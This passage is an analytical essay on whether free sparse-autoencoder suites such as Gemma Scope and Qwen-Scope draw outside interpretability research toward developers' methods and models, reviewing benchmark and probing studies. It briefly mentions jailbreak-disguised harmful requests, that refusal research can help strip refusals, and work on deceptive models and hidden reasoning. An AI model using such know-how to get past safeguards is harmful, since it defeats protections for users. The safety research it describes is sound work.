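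Researchers could apply the same method to dictionaries by counting the institutions that publish interpretability work on Gemma 2 for the first time, before and after August 2024, and comparing the change with that for similar models that had no suite. The result would be harder to interpret than the mouse study's because Google chose to cover its own new models, which would have attracted new users anyway. Suites for other popular models also followed quickly, so few good comparison models remain.

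### Satellite images and the skills to use them

Images from the US government's Landsat satellites are another costly research input that became free. According to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*, the US Geological Survey made the images free and openly available in 2008, and use then grew exponentially. By 2020, the Web of Science database listed 27,392 papers on Landsat. Like downloads of a dictionary, these figures cover all users, not only those who needed the free release. They include groups that had bought images before, and the paper count includes papers from before 2008.

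Landsat images are also harder to replace than a dictionary. A university can't launch its own satellite, and no one can now photograph a forest as it was in 1985. Even if free images did bring in many new researchers, free dictionaries might bring in fewer, because many people who want a dictionary could make one.

Air-quality research suggests that researchers who can download an artifact may still be unable to use it. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* reports on a workshop about combining satellite data with measurements from cheap fine-particle sensors. Most participants said that the main barrier to doing so was a lack of technical knowledge or computing capacity. Scientists in wealthy countries do most of the research that combines the two, even when the measurements come from poorer countries.

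Chiara could run into the same problem. Neuronpedia and NDIF can supply much of the computing her college lacks, but she has never trained an SAE, and she would have to learn to recognise a latent whose label is wrong. A free suite comes with a tutorial, but a well-equipped group in Berlin or London is more likely than her college to have someone who has done this before.

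## Whether releases draw outside work toward the developer's methods

People who learn interpretability on free dictionaries learn a method along with the tool. The steering argument depends on researchers choosing what to work on based on cost (premise S2), and on the resulting work serving the developer more than the displaced work would have served the field (premise S3). How much this steering matters depends on whether work with dictionaries is worth doing (premise A1). If dictionaries were clearly the best method available, drawing people toward them would do little harm.

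### How a release can influence the choice of method

A free suite lowers the price of dictionary work relative to other methods, but it can also influence researchers in other ways.

Convenience is one reason releases draw outside work toward the developer's methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of probes, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose a particular Gemma Scope SAE for several experiments because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. They note that a researcher could study an ordinary classifier in much the same way, by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, but that the infrastructure already exists for SAEs. Software libraries probably have a similar effect, since comparing the methods a library includes is easier than writing a new one.

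Recommended settings can also draw outside work toward the developer's methods, because newcomers have little reason to start with different ones. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* advises most people who study behavioural traits to use residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

Teaching may have a longer-lasting influence. According to the same announcement, ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, will replace the 2024 Gemma Scope models in its materials with the new suite. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that popular guides to the field often start their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. Students who rely on these guides may never learn about the older methods.

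Developers also publish lists of research problems. The Gemma Scope 2 paper lists 22 questions, nearly all of which involve SAEs or transcoders. Its authors write that they are "less excited" about new SAE architectures, which discourages one kind of dictionary research but leaves many others. In four of the questions, under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", Google DeepMind asks outsiders to compare SAEs with simple baselines and to test how robust claims about SAE latents are. A developer trying to persuade researchers to adopt its method would probably leave these questions out.

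Mentoring influences researchers more directly than downloading a released artifact does. Kantamneni's project was part of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and its main senior author was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning.

### The rush to SAEs began before the large suites

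These channels explain how a release could change researchers' plans, but they don't establish that one did. The history of the field suggests that many people turned to SAEs for reasons other than cost.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that study language models. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP), whose researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016 and started a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The other, which calls its work mechanistic interpretability, formed later, and many of its members came from AI safety. Until mid-2023, this newer community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers. NLP researchers complained that it kept reinventing their methods.

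Saphra and Wiegreffe write that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus of the mechanistic community, and they give SAEs as an example. A flurry of follow-up work appeared after Bricken and colleagues published promising results in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite 11 examples, all from 2024, including Gemma Scope. The suite therefore resulted from existing interest in SAEs, though it may have prolonged that interest.

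They also describe social and financial reasons to join in. Students need advisers, and charities concerned with AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. NLP researchers had been working on sparse representations since at least 2018 without a comparable rush into the field. Prestige and funding may explain the difference better than the cost of obtaining a dictionary does.

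Developers follow one another too. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on cross-layer transcoders as a reason for including multi-layer tools in Gemma Scope 2. The phrase "the developer's methods" is therefore imprecise, since Google invented the JumpReLU variant of the SAE but people at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere developed much of the rest.

To isolate the effect of cost, someone could check whether the ratio of dictionary studies to probe studies rose faster for models with a free suite than for similar models without one. Lamsiyah and colleagues' register is not enough for this because it covers only SAE studies. So S2 is plausible for methods, but there is little evidence for it.

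### AxBench

The strongest evidence against the steering argument is that outsiders used the free dictionaries to show that other methods worked better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with about a dozen alternatives. Most of the team was at Stanford and none worked at Google, although they thank Nanda for suggestions on choosing SAE latents.

They tested two layers in each of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For the methods that learn from labelled data, GPT-4o mini helped write 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

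The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to tell whether a passage contains the concept. The score is the probability that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without, so 0.5 is chance. In steering, a method has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

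$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train small additions to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
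| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes a few lines of code, but it did better than the SAEs at both detection and steering. Much of the SAEs' problem with detection came from the labels used to choose latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. When they ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose a latent, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

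The alternatives to SAEs were also cheap. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost under $140, plus the compute to learn the directions. Wu and colleagues built dictionaries this way using ReFT-r1 and difference in means, then released them, and Neuronpedia now hosts them. Google's release therefore helped produce free alternatives to the SAE.

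*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, presents a supervised pipeline for selecting and labelling latents that brought SAEs close to LoRA's steering score. This suggests that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs. But LoRA was well behind prompting in the original results, and part of the appeal of SAEs is that they find directions without supervision, which this pipeline requires.

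### Sparse probing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help researchers build probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. They used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments with Llama Scope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. Kantamneni, Engels and Max Tegmark were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The other two authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, worked at Google DeepMind and had helped make Gemma Scope.

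The study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Each SAE probe used only the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

The team tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improved the final test score. The simulated practitioner chose the probe that did best on separate validation data, since picking the best of many SAEs on the test data would have overstated the method's performance. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

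The team had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be harder to mislead. They tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data, but SAE probes gave no consistent advantage under any of these conditions. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

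The results depended heavily on the baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the probes used each latent's highest activation across the whole text, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

SAEs helped the team find faults in its data. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had marked as grammatical. But an ordinary classifier also flagged such sentences.

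### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether good benchmark scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They came from HSE University in Moscow and several other institutes, and none worked at Google. Unlike the other two teams, they trained their own SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B, because their test requires changing the training process, which isn't possible with an SAE that is already trained.

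The team set parts of an SAE to random values, then froze them or let training change them only slightly. In one baseline, the decoder's directions were frozen. In another, they could move only a little from their starting points. In a third, the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was frozen except for its thresholds. If the usual tests measure meaningful learning, these SAEs should score far worse than normal ones.

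Normal SAEs often scored about the same as the baselines. On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, automatic labels predicted the activity of latents with a score of 0.90 for one type of normal SAE and 0.88 for a version whose directions had to stay near their starting points. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the country a city is in without changing the language its people speak, the normal SAE scored 0.72 and the constrained version 0.73. On detecting concepts with a single latent, the normal SAE scored 0.72 and the best random baseline 0.69.

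But no single baseline did this well on everything. The baseline with fixed directions scored 0.69 on detection but only 0.55 on editing. In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, normal SAEs were significantly better on detection in 21 and on editing in 20. The evidence against the tests is stronger than the evidence against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. The problem is also old. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that by 2019 NLP researchers had found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

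A university group could have run these experiments. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100. If every repeat was a separate training run, the 30 comparisons needed 108 SAEs and about 1,300 GPU-hours, or nearly eight weeks on a single A100.

### What the tests imply for A1

Together, these results make A1 doubtful when researchers already know which concept they want and can get examples of it. In that case, a probe will usually detect the concept better than an SAE, and a prompt will usually steer the model better.

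The case for using dictionaries is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a reusable set of latents can support exploration beyond tasks defined in advance. None of the three studies tested this directly, although Kantamneni's discovery of bad labels comes close.

An incomplete release can also put the method at a disadvantage. In Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison of ways to control Llama's language, difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to activations at layer 20 and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents at layer 25. But the two versions had different layers available, and Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the SAE itself.

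### Whether criticism is also a form of steering

A supporter of the steering argument could say that these critics were steered too. Wu and colleagues took their concepts, layers and models from what Google had released. They say they preferred models with ready-made SAEs to save on training, and they could not go beyond the 9B model because no public list of concepts existed for the 27B SAEs. Skilled researchers spent months finding out whether Google's SAEs were any good, and some of them might otherwise have studied something else.

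This is a fair point about attention, and it supports S2 much more than S3. Negative results are useful to everyone who has to choose a method, including people who never use a Gemma model. AxBench also introduced a new steering method and a benchmark that accepts any concept a researcher can describe. If all work on a method counts as work for its developer, whatever the work finds, then S3 is true by definition and is no longer a reason to object.

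Criticism of SAEs can still leave other methods unexamined. Showing that SAEs lose to probes at detecting known concepts does not show what a third, untested method might have found. The red-teaming questions in Google's list also keep critics focused on SAEs. But the field had invested heavily in SAEs by 2025, so they needed testing, and free dictionaries reduced the compute required.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

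The critics also influenced Google. In March 2025, about eight months after the first Gemma Scope, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, several of whom had helped make the suite, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had used probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes using five or more SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, although the team had predicted the opposite.

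The team suspected that its own SAEs contributed to the gap, because the original suite's SAEs for chat models had not been trained on the models' replies. Further training on real conversations improved the results but did not close the gap.

Smith and colleagues write that these results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cite negative results from AxBench, Kantamneni's study, and a study by Farrell and colleagues, which found that SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind staff co-authored the last two, so only AxBench was fully independent. Still, people at Stanford used a free product and helped persuade its makers to put less effort into the technology behind it, which is the opposite of the influence the steering argument describes.

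The team speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, and said it would turn to other subjects, including the differences between versions of a model, models trained to be deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. It still liked SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, and had used them to discover that only the harmless requests in its training data contained questions.

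In a comment on the post, Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed the reasoning. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, so the experiment was better evidence about the task than about SAEs. He thought researchers had chosen poor tasks for showing what interpretability can do. He thought a better task would be to stop a model from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when guessing their profession, without using data that separates the two.

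In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a more comprehensive suite than the first. In the announcement, the company says it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hopes the suite will be useful to the community.

### Two readings of the second release

On a pessimistic reading, outsiders are taking up a method that its developer has moved on from. Students on the ARENA course will practise on SAEs whose creators have already turned to other research, and some may commit to several years of doctoral work based on that training.

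This goes too far, because the team stopped prioritising improvements to SAEs but kept using them. Gemma Scope 2 suits the uses the team still believed in. It has more for chat models, and its transcoders let people trace how a particular behaviour arises. The announcement also states the change of priority and links to the reasons, so its readers can take this into account, though a student who meets the suite only through a course may not know about the change.

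The other reading is that a developer gains little by steering outside researchers toward a method it no longer prioritises. If Google had wanted free labour for its main research programme, it could have released tools for its new research topics.

But the team does gain from outside work. The list of problems includes whether SAEs can detect the traces of finetuning, whether they can reveal deceptive planning, and what happens when a model's written reasoning is unfaithful. These overlap with the subjects the team chose in March, so outside work on them could help it directly. The second suite also uses techniques that outsiders helped develop, including Matryoshka training, which changes the SAE's loss to reduce feature absorption, and a short extra round of training that trains some of the SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

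The second reading is better supported, at least for methods. Google's gains from outside research on SAEs look modest, and its rivals can use the same published results, so S3 remains unproven. But the pessimistic reading also includes the objection that a release could draw people toward a mediocre method and leave the whole field worse off, even if the developer gains nothing.

### How free information can narrow a search

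Economists have studied how this might happen through the streetlight effect, named after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, modelled it as a game in which people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. Everyone sees the results after the first round, and several people can choose the same project without splitting its payoff.

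Suppose five researchers choose among five methods over two rounds. Each method independently has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5, and a 20% chance of being worth 10. With no information, they do best if each tries a different method, which earns each of them 3 on average. In the second round, they all switch to the best method found. There is a 67% chance that at least one method is worth 10, and the best is worth about 8 on average. Each researcher therefore earns about 11 on average over the two rounds.

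Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one method is worth 5. A researcher who tries something else expects to earn 3 instead of 5 in the first round, a loss of 2. There is a 20% chance of finding a method worth 10, which would add 5 in the second round, so the expected gain is only 1. Everyone therefore chooses the known method twice and earns 10. The group is worse off and has no chance of finding the best method, even though the information was accurate and everyone acted sensibly.

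Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a similar game online. Revealing a medium-value option reduced the group's total payoff by 5% and its chance of finding the best option by 56%, compared with revealing nothing. Revealing a low-value option had no significant effect, and revealing a high-value one helped.

They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. A later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely for diseases with moderately promising genes found before 2000 than for diseases whose early candidates had all looked poor. Diseases with promising early genes might differ in other ways, so the team ran another analysis using the genes that humans share with laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first, whether or not they matter most for the disease. This analysis supported the original finding.

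The comparison with dictionaries is imperfect because a suite lowers the cost of a method, whereas the experiment revealed an option's value. The genetic study is closer, because people there first examined the genes that were cheapest to study. In the game, one person's discovery also benefits everyone equally, while scientists get extra credit for being first. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that competition to be first weakens the effect but does not remove it.

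The finding about low-value options matters most here. Free dictionaries were most likely to keep people from trying alternatives in 2024, when SAEs looked like a method of at least medium value. Critics then showed that SAEs do poorly at probing and steering, which gave researchers a reason to look elsewhere for those tasks. The risk remains for exploration and debugging, where SAEs still look moderately useful.

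### How quickly the favoured tools change

New tools from other developers also give researchers reasons to move on. Of the nine releases featured at the top of Neuronpedia's list in late November 2026, five came from Anthropic or its fellows, two from Google DeepMind, one from Fudan University and one from independent researchers. Anthropic's releases included the dictionary-free natural language autoencoders, a tool for examining attention heads and, most recently, the Jacobian Lens. The site's latest newsletter announced pages for 8.6 million individual neurons, which SAEs were meant to replace as the unit of analysis.

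This limits how long any one release can keep researchers using its method. But seven of the nine featured releases came from two companies or their fellows, and one of those companies helps fund the site. A researcher who always adopts the newest free tool may change methods every year and still follow the same developers.

Researchers are also still training SAEs. Since Google DeepMind made SAEs a lower priority, Alibaba has released its suite, and Chanin has trained SAEs for Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4, so at least some people outside the big developers still find the method worth their own computing time.

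## Whether releases draw outside work toward the developer's models

Researchers can apply a method developed on one company's model to another's, but a dictionary works only on the model it was trained on. Gemma Scope, for example, reduces the compute needed for SAE research only on Gemma 2. The steering argument could therefore be stronger for the choice of model than for the choice of method, if researchers choose models that have dictionaries (S2) and this harms the field (S3). The same restriction affects premise A3 of the access argument, that the released dictionaries suit the questions academics want to ask, because many of those questions concern models that no suite covers.

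### Why a dictionary fits only one model

A language model starts training from random numbers, and nothing in the process determines which direction will represent which concept. In the toy dictionary, the latent for French text has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and the latent for legal language has direction (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). If the encoder measures a latent by multiplying its direction by the activation, number by number, and adding the results, an activation of (3, 4, 0, 0) scores 5 for French and 0 for legal language.

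A second model could be identical except that the first and third numbers of every activation are swapped, with the weights rearranged to match. It would give exactly the same answers as the first model, but its activation for the same text would be (0, 4, 3, 0), which the old dictionary would score as 3.2 for French and 1.8 for legal language. Models that companies train separately differ far more than these two.

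A dictionary trained on one model often can't run on another because their activations have different lengths. It is worse when the lengths match, because the dictionary runs without an error message but its labels are meaningless. This would happen with a Llama Scope dictionary on Qwen3-8B, since activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 numbers.

### From a base model to its chat version

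Dictionaries carry over between closely related models. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations, which leaves most of its directions roughly unchanged. He and colleagues tested this with 64 Llama Scope SAEs trained on the residual stream of the base model. They ran about 4,000 conversations through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version, and replaced its activations with each SAE's reconstruction. This makes the model worse at predicting text, and the increase in loss shows how much the SAE fails to capture.

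For one SAE at layer 15, the loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. He et al. think the rise was smaller in the chat model because predictions on chat text are less sensitive to small errors, not because the SAE suits that model better. Only the SAEs at the last layer did noticeably worse on the chat model than on the base model.

The SAEs did slightly worse on longer documents. They were trained on 1,024-token passages, and near the end of 8,192-token passages their reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data.

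An average loss can hide a gap that matters to a particular project. If the SAE has no latent for something the model learned only in chat training, such as a way of refusing requests, the loss may barely change because few tokens depend on it. Google DeepMind therefore made the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 by training the base dictionaries further on conversations in which the Gemma 3 chat models answered user prompts from two public collections. Starting from the base dictionaries also lets researchers compare a latent before and after chat training. The earlier results from Smith and colleagues suggest that the further training is worthwhile.

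More extensive retraining may require new SAEs. The Fudan group made a separate set for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering.

### When the next generation arrives

Google trained Gemma 3 from scratch, so the Gemma 2 dictionaries were no use for it. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, and its own suite of dictionaries came out nine months later, in December. Gemma 4 followed in 2026. In late November, Neuronpedia listed Google's suites for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but the only SAEs it listed specifically for Gemma 4 were Chanin's.

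*BioRefusalAudit*, a May 2026 hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, is an example of what researchers do before a suite is released. It reports that Google had no suite for Gemma 4, so the team trained its own SAE for one of the smaller Gemma 4 models. The team had also trained two SAEs for Gemma 2, one of them on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, but its main Gemma 2 results use Gemma Scope.

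Researchers who need only one dictionary can still move to a new generation of models, because training one now takes little compute. Someone who wants to trace a computation through every layer has to wait for a release, find a lot of compute, or stay with the older model.

Many researchers still use the older model, Gemma 2. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) runs its Gemma experiments at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from the original Gemma Scope. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses the same layer of the same model, along with GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model. Its Gemma SAEs come from a public benchmark that had released them in only one size, 4,096 latents.

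Researchers can judge a new SAE design more easily on an old model because dozens of other designs already have scores at the same layer. The model's age hardly matters for this work. But a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024 is poorly suited to studying how current models plan or deceive. A3 therefore holds well for research on SAEs themselves but much less well for research on the newest models, where the safety questions are more pressing.

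### The developers' stated aims

Google was open about wanting researchers to choose its models. When Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope in July 2024, they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research" and to speed up the field's work in general. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement concentrates on safety problems such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and flattery, and doesn't repeat the hope about model families.

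Alibaba's aims are more practical. The full title of *Qwen-Scope* calls the latents "development tools", and the paper gives several examples:

- To find out whether two benchmarks test the same abilities, the Qwen team compares the latents that each one activates.
- To stop a model from slipping into the wrong language, the team adds a penalty on that language's latents during fine-tuning.
- To cure endless repetition, it turns up the latents for repetition, collects the bad answers that result, and uses them as negative examples in reinforcement learning.

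An outside researcher who improves any of these techniques helps Alibaba make better Qwen models. Anyone who fine-tunes a Qwen model can use the improved techniques too, and so can a rival that trains SAEs on its own models. But Alibaba can apply them without training new SAEs.

A developer can gain in other ways when many people study its model. Outsiders find faults for free, write software that supports the model, and get to know it before they apply for jobs or choose a model for a product. A drawback is that public research on how a model refuses requests can help people remove the refusals.

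### What the field gains from a shared model

Results are easier to compare and correct when researchers study the same model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, one team explained the networks' method using representation theory, a branch of mathematics. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and found an account that covers both. If each team had studied a different kind of network, they might never have discovered that they disagreed.

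A shared suite makes such checks even easier, because a paper can refer to a latent by its number and any reader can look it up and test it. Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped that Llama Scope would give researchers a "common language" in this sense.

Researchers who all study the same model may mistake its peculiarities for general facts. A second suite of artifacts, built on a different model, helps reduce this risk. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests labels mainly on Gemma 3 27B, then repeats the core analyses on two smaller Gemma 3 models and on Llama-3.1-8B, using Llama Scope. The broad pattern was the same in both families. The Llama check required little compute because a university group had already trained the dictionaries.

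S3 depends on which models people would have studied otherwise. In the survey behind NDIF, most recent interpretability papers used models that scored poorly on a test of general knowledge. If Gemma Scope led someone to study Gemma 2 9B instead of GPT-2 small, the field probably gained a more relevant result, whatever Google gained. The loss is clearer if it drew someone away from the Olmo models, because their developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes their training text. Barez and colleagues discuss OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output to passages in its training text. Outsiders can't do this with Gemma because Google hasn't published the text.

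### Did the suites change which models people study?

The obvious test is to count papers by model before and after each release. Lamsiyah and colleagues come closest to having this data. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 appear often in their examples, but they don't publish totals by model. Those totals would also cover only SAE studies, so they couldn't show whether researchers had switched to Gemma from other models.

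A few papers explain why they used particular models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses standard public models and SAEs in order to audit what practitioners actually use. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models, all of which had SAEs on Neuronpedia. Wu and colleagues, who made AxBench, also said they preferred models with ready-made SAEs.

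This is better evidence for S2 than there was for methods, but it comes from people who had already decided to work on dictionaries. An audit of public SAEs, for example, has to use models that have them. We can't tell from these papers whether a researcher who was planning to train probes on Olmo switched to Gemma.

Researchers also concentrated on a few models long before anyone released a suite. Barez and colleagues mention "BERTology", the name for a large body of research on BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Later, GPT-2 small became a standard subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. They had no dictionaries, and OpenAI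 had done nothing special to attract them, but the model was small, free to download and familiar.

People also make dictionaries for models because they are already popular. Llama Scope, which introduces a suite of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, describes the model as widely used. Gemma 2 2B would have attracted researchers even without Gemma Scope, since it runs on a single ordinary graphics card and was much more capable than GPT-2.

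Comparing models within one family would give a cleaner answer, because the developer, licence and reputation are the same. Google released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of Gemma 2 9B but only some layers of Gemma 2 27B. If the available SAEs strongly influence which model researchers choose, the 9B model should have a larger lead over the 27B model in studies that use SAEs than in studies that don't. The 27B model needs more compute in both kinds of study, so compute alone wouldn't explain the difference. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 allow a second test, because Google released a suite for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 4.

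### Dictionaries from other people

Researchers would be locked in to a developer's models if switching were so hard that they stayed even when another model suited them better. Neuronpedia's list from late November 2026 is evidence against strong lock-in. Only five of its 37 releases come from a company working on its own models. The rest include tools from other companies and dictionaries from universities, non-profits and individuals.

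| Models on Neuronpedia's list | Number | Dictionaries from the model's developer | Dictionaries from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | 15 | Gemma Scope; Gemma Scope 2 | Chanin, Stanford, Anthropic's fellows |
| Gemma 4 | 6 | None listed | Chanin |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3.6 | 12 | *Qwen-Scope* | Chanin, Adam Karvonen |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 3 | None listed | Fudan University, Goodfire, EleutherAI |
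| Olmo 3 | 2 | None listed | Chanin, Bartosz Cywinski |
| gpt-oss | 1 | None listed | Andy Arditi |
| GPT-2 small | 1 | OpenAI | Joseph Bloom and others |

The other three models are DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small Pythia model and one of OpenAI's sparse-circuit models.

A model can become a common subject of research without a suite from its developer. Llama is the clearest example. Meta has no release on the list, yet a university, a company and a non-profit have all made dictionaries for its models.

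But most of these releases are much smaller than a developer's suite. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offers one layer of each model. The page for Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* shows a dictionary for layer 30 of the 31B model, but visitors can't run their own text through it, and to do that they need hardware that can hold the model. One layer is enough to look for a concept or try steering, but not to trace a computation through the whole model. For that, the choice is still mostly between Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B and the models in *Qwen-Scope*, which covers only the residual stream.

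Independent makers of SAEs have their own reasons for choosing a model. Goodfire also uses its SAEs in its interpretability service. Chanin used compute left over from a MATS stipend to train dictionaries for Gemma 2 and the 1B version of Gemma 3. Google has released its own dictionaries for both generations.

Two companies also account for about three-quarters of the list, with 21 Gemma and 12 Qwen models out of 43. This is partly because they publish many versions. Gemma 3 alone has ten entries, a base and a chat model in each of five sizes. The suites can't be the whole explanation either. Google has no suite for the six Gemma 4 models, and *Qwen-Scope* doesn't cover seven of the 12 Qwen models, so people have added at least 13 models from these families without a developer's suite to draw them. Earlier suites may have drawn some of these people more slowly, by making the families familiar.

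This evidence supports a weak version of the argument that releases steer outside work toward the developer's models. Suites probably keep people who already use dictionaries on the models those suites cover, sometimes for years after better models come out. There is little sign that suites tie the field to one company, and it is unclear whether the research they displaced would have been more useful.

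### Closed models

A larger problem is that no suite covers the companies' strongest models. Neuronpedia lists no version of Claude or Gemini. Outsiders can't run new text through OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 or the dictionaries Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which has 34 million latents.

Academics therefore study open models partly in the hope that the results apply to closed ones. This hope has some basis in universality, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's core hypotheses: models trained separately tend to learn similar representations. Work cited by He and colleagues suggests that such similarities are easier to see in SAE latents than in neurons. If so, a finding such as "a few latents control refusal" might hold for Claude as well as Gemma, though researchers would have to find the latents again in Claude.

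The hypothesis is least secure for the leading closed models, where it matters most. Google DeepMind covered Gemma 3 27B partly because some behaviours appear only in larger models, and the closed models are probably much larger still. Barez and colleagues report that even within one model, a steering vector made from one set of examples often works less well on a related task. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a finding carries over to a different model without testing it.

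Only the developers can run that test. If a university group discovers how Gemma 3 hides its reasoning, Google can look for the same mechanism in Gemini, while the group can't. Anthropic can also look for it in Claude, and OpenAI in its own models. Outside work ends up more useful to these companies than to the people who did it, but that advantage comes from having a closed model, not from having released the suite, so it doesn't seem to support S3.

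### Undisclosed training text

Outsiders also can't reproduce the developers' suites exactly, because neither Google nor Alibaba has published the text it used. Google trained the base dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, and Alibaba used in-house pretraining data for its suite.

Access to the text used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) matters most when a researcher can't find a latent. If a researcher searches every Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for a latent about Welsh land law and finds none, Gemma 3 may have no separate representation of the subject, or the SAEs may have seen too few examples to learn one. With Llama Scope, the researcher could estimate how often the subject comes up by searching SlimPajama, the public text collection that the Fudan group sampled. With Gemma Scope 2, the best option is to train another SAE on text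 that mentions Welsh land law.

An SAE may benefit from training on the same private mixture of text as the model, because that text is more likely to contain the concepts the model learned. Academics can't buy this mixture, so the release gives them something that a grant of compute would not. Nobody knows how much the private text improves the dictionaries. He et al. got good results with public text, but only Google can run a direct comparison on Gemma.

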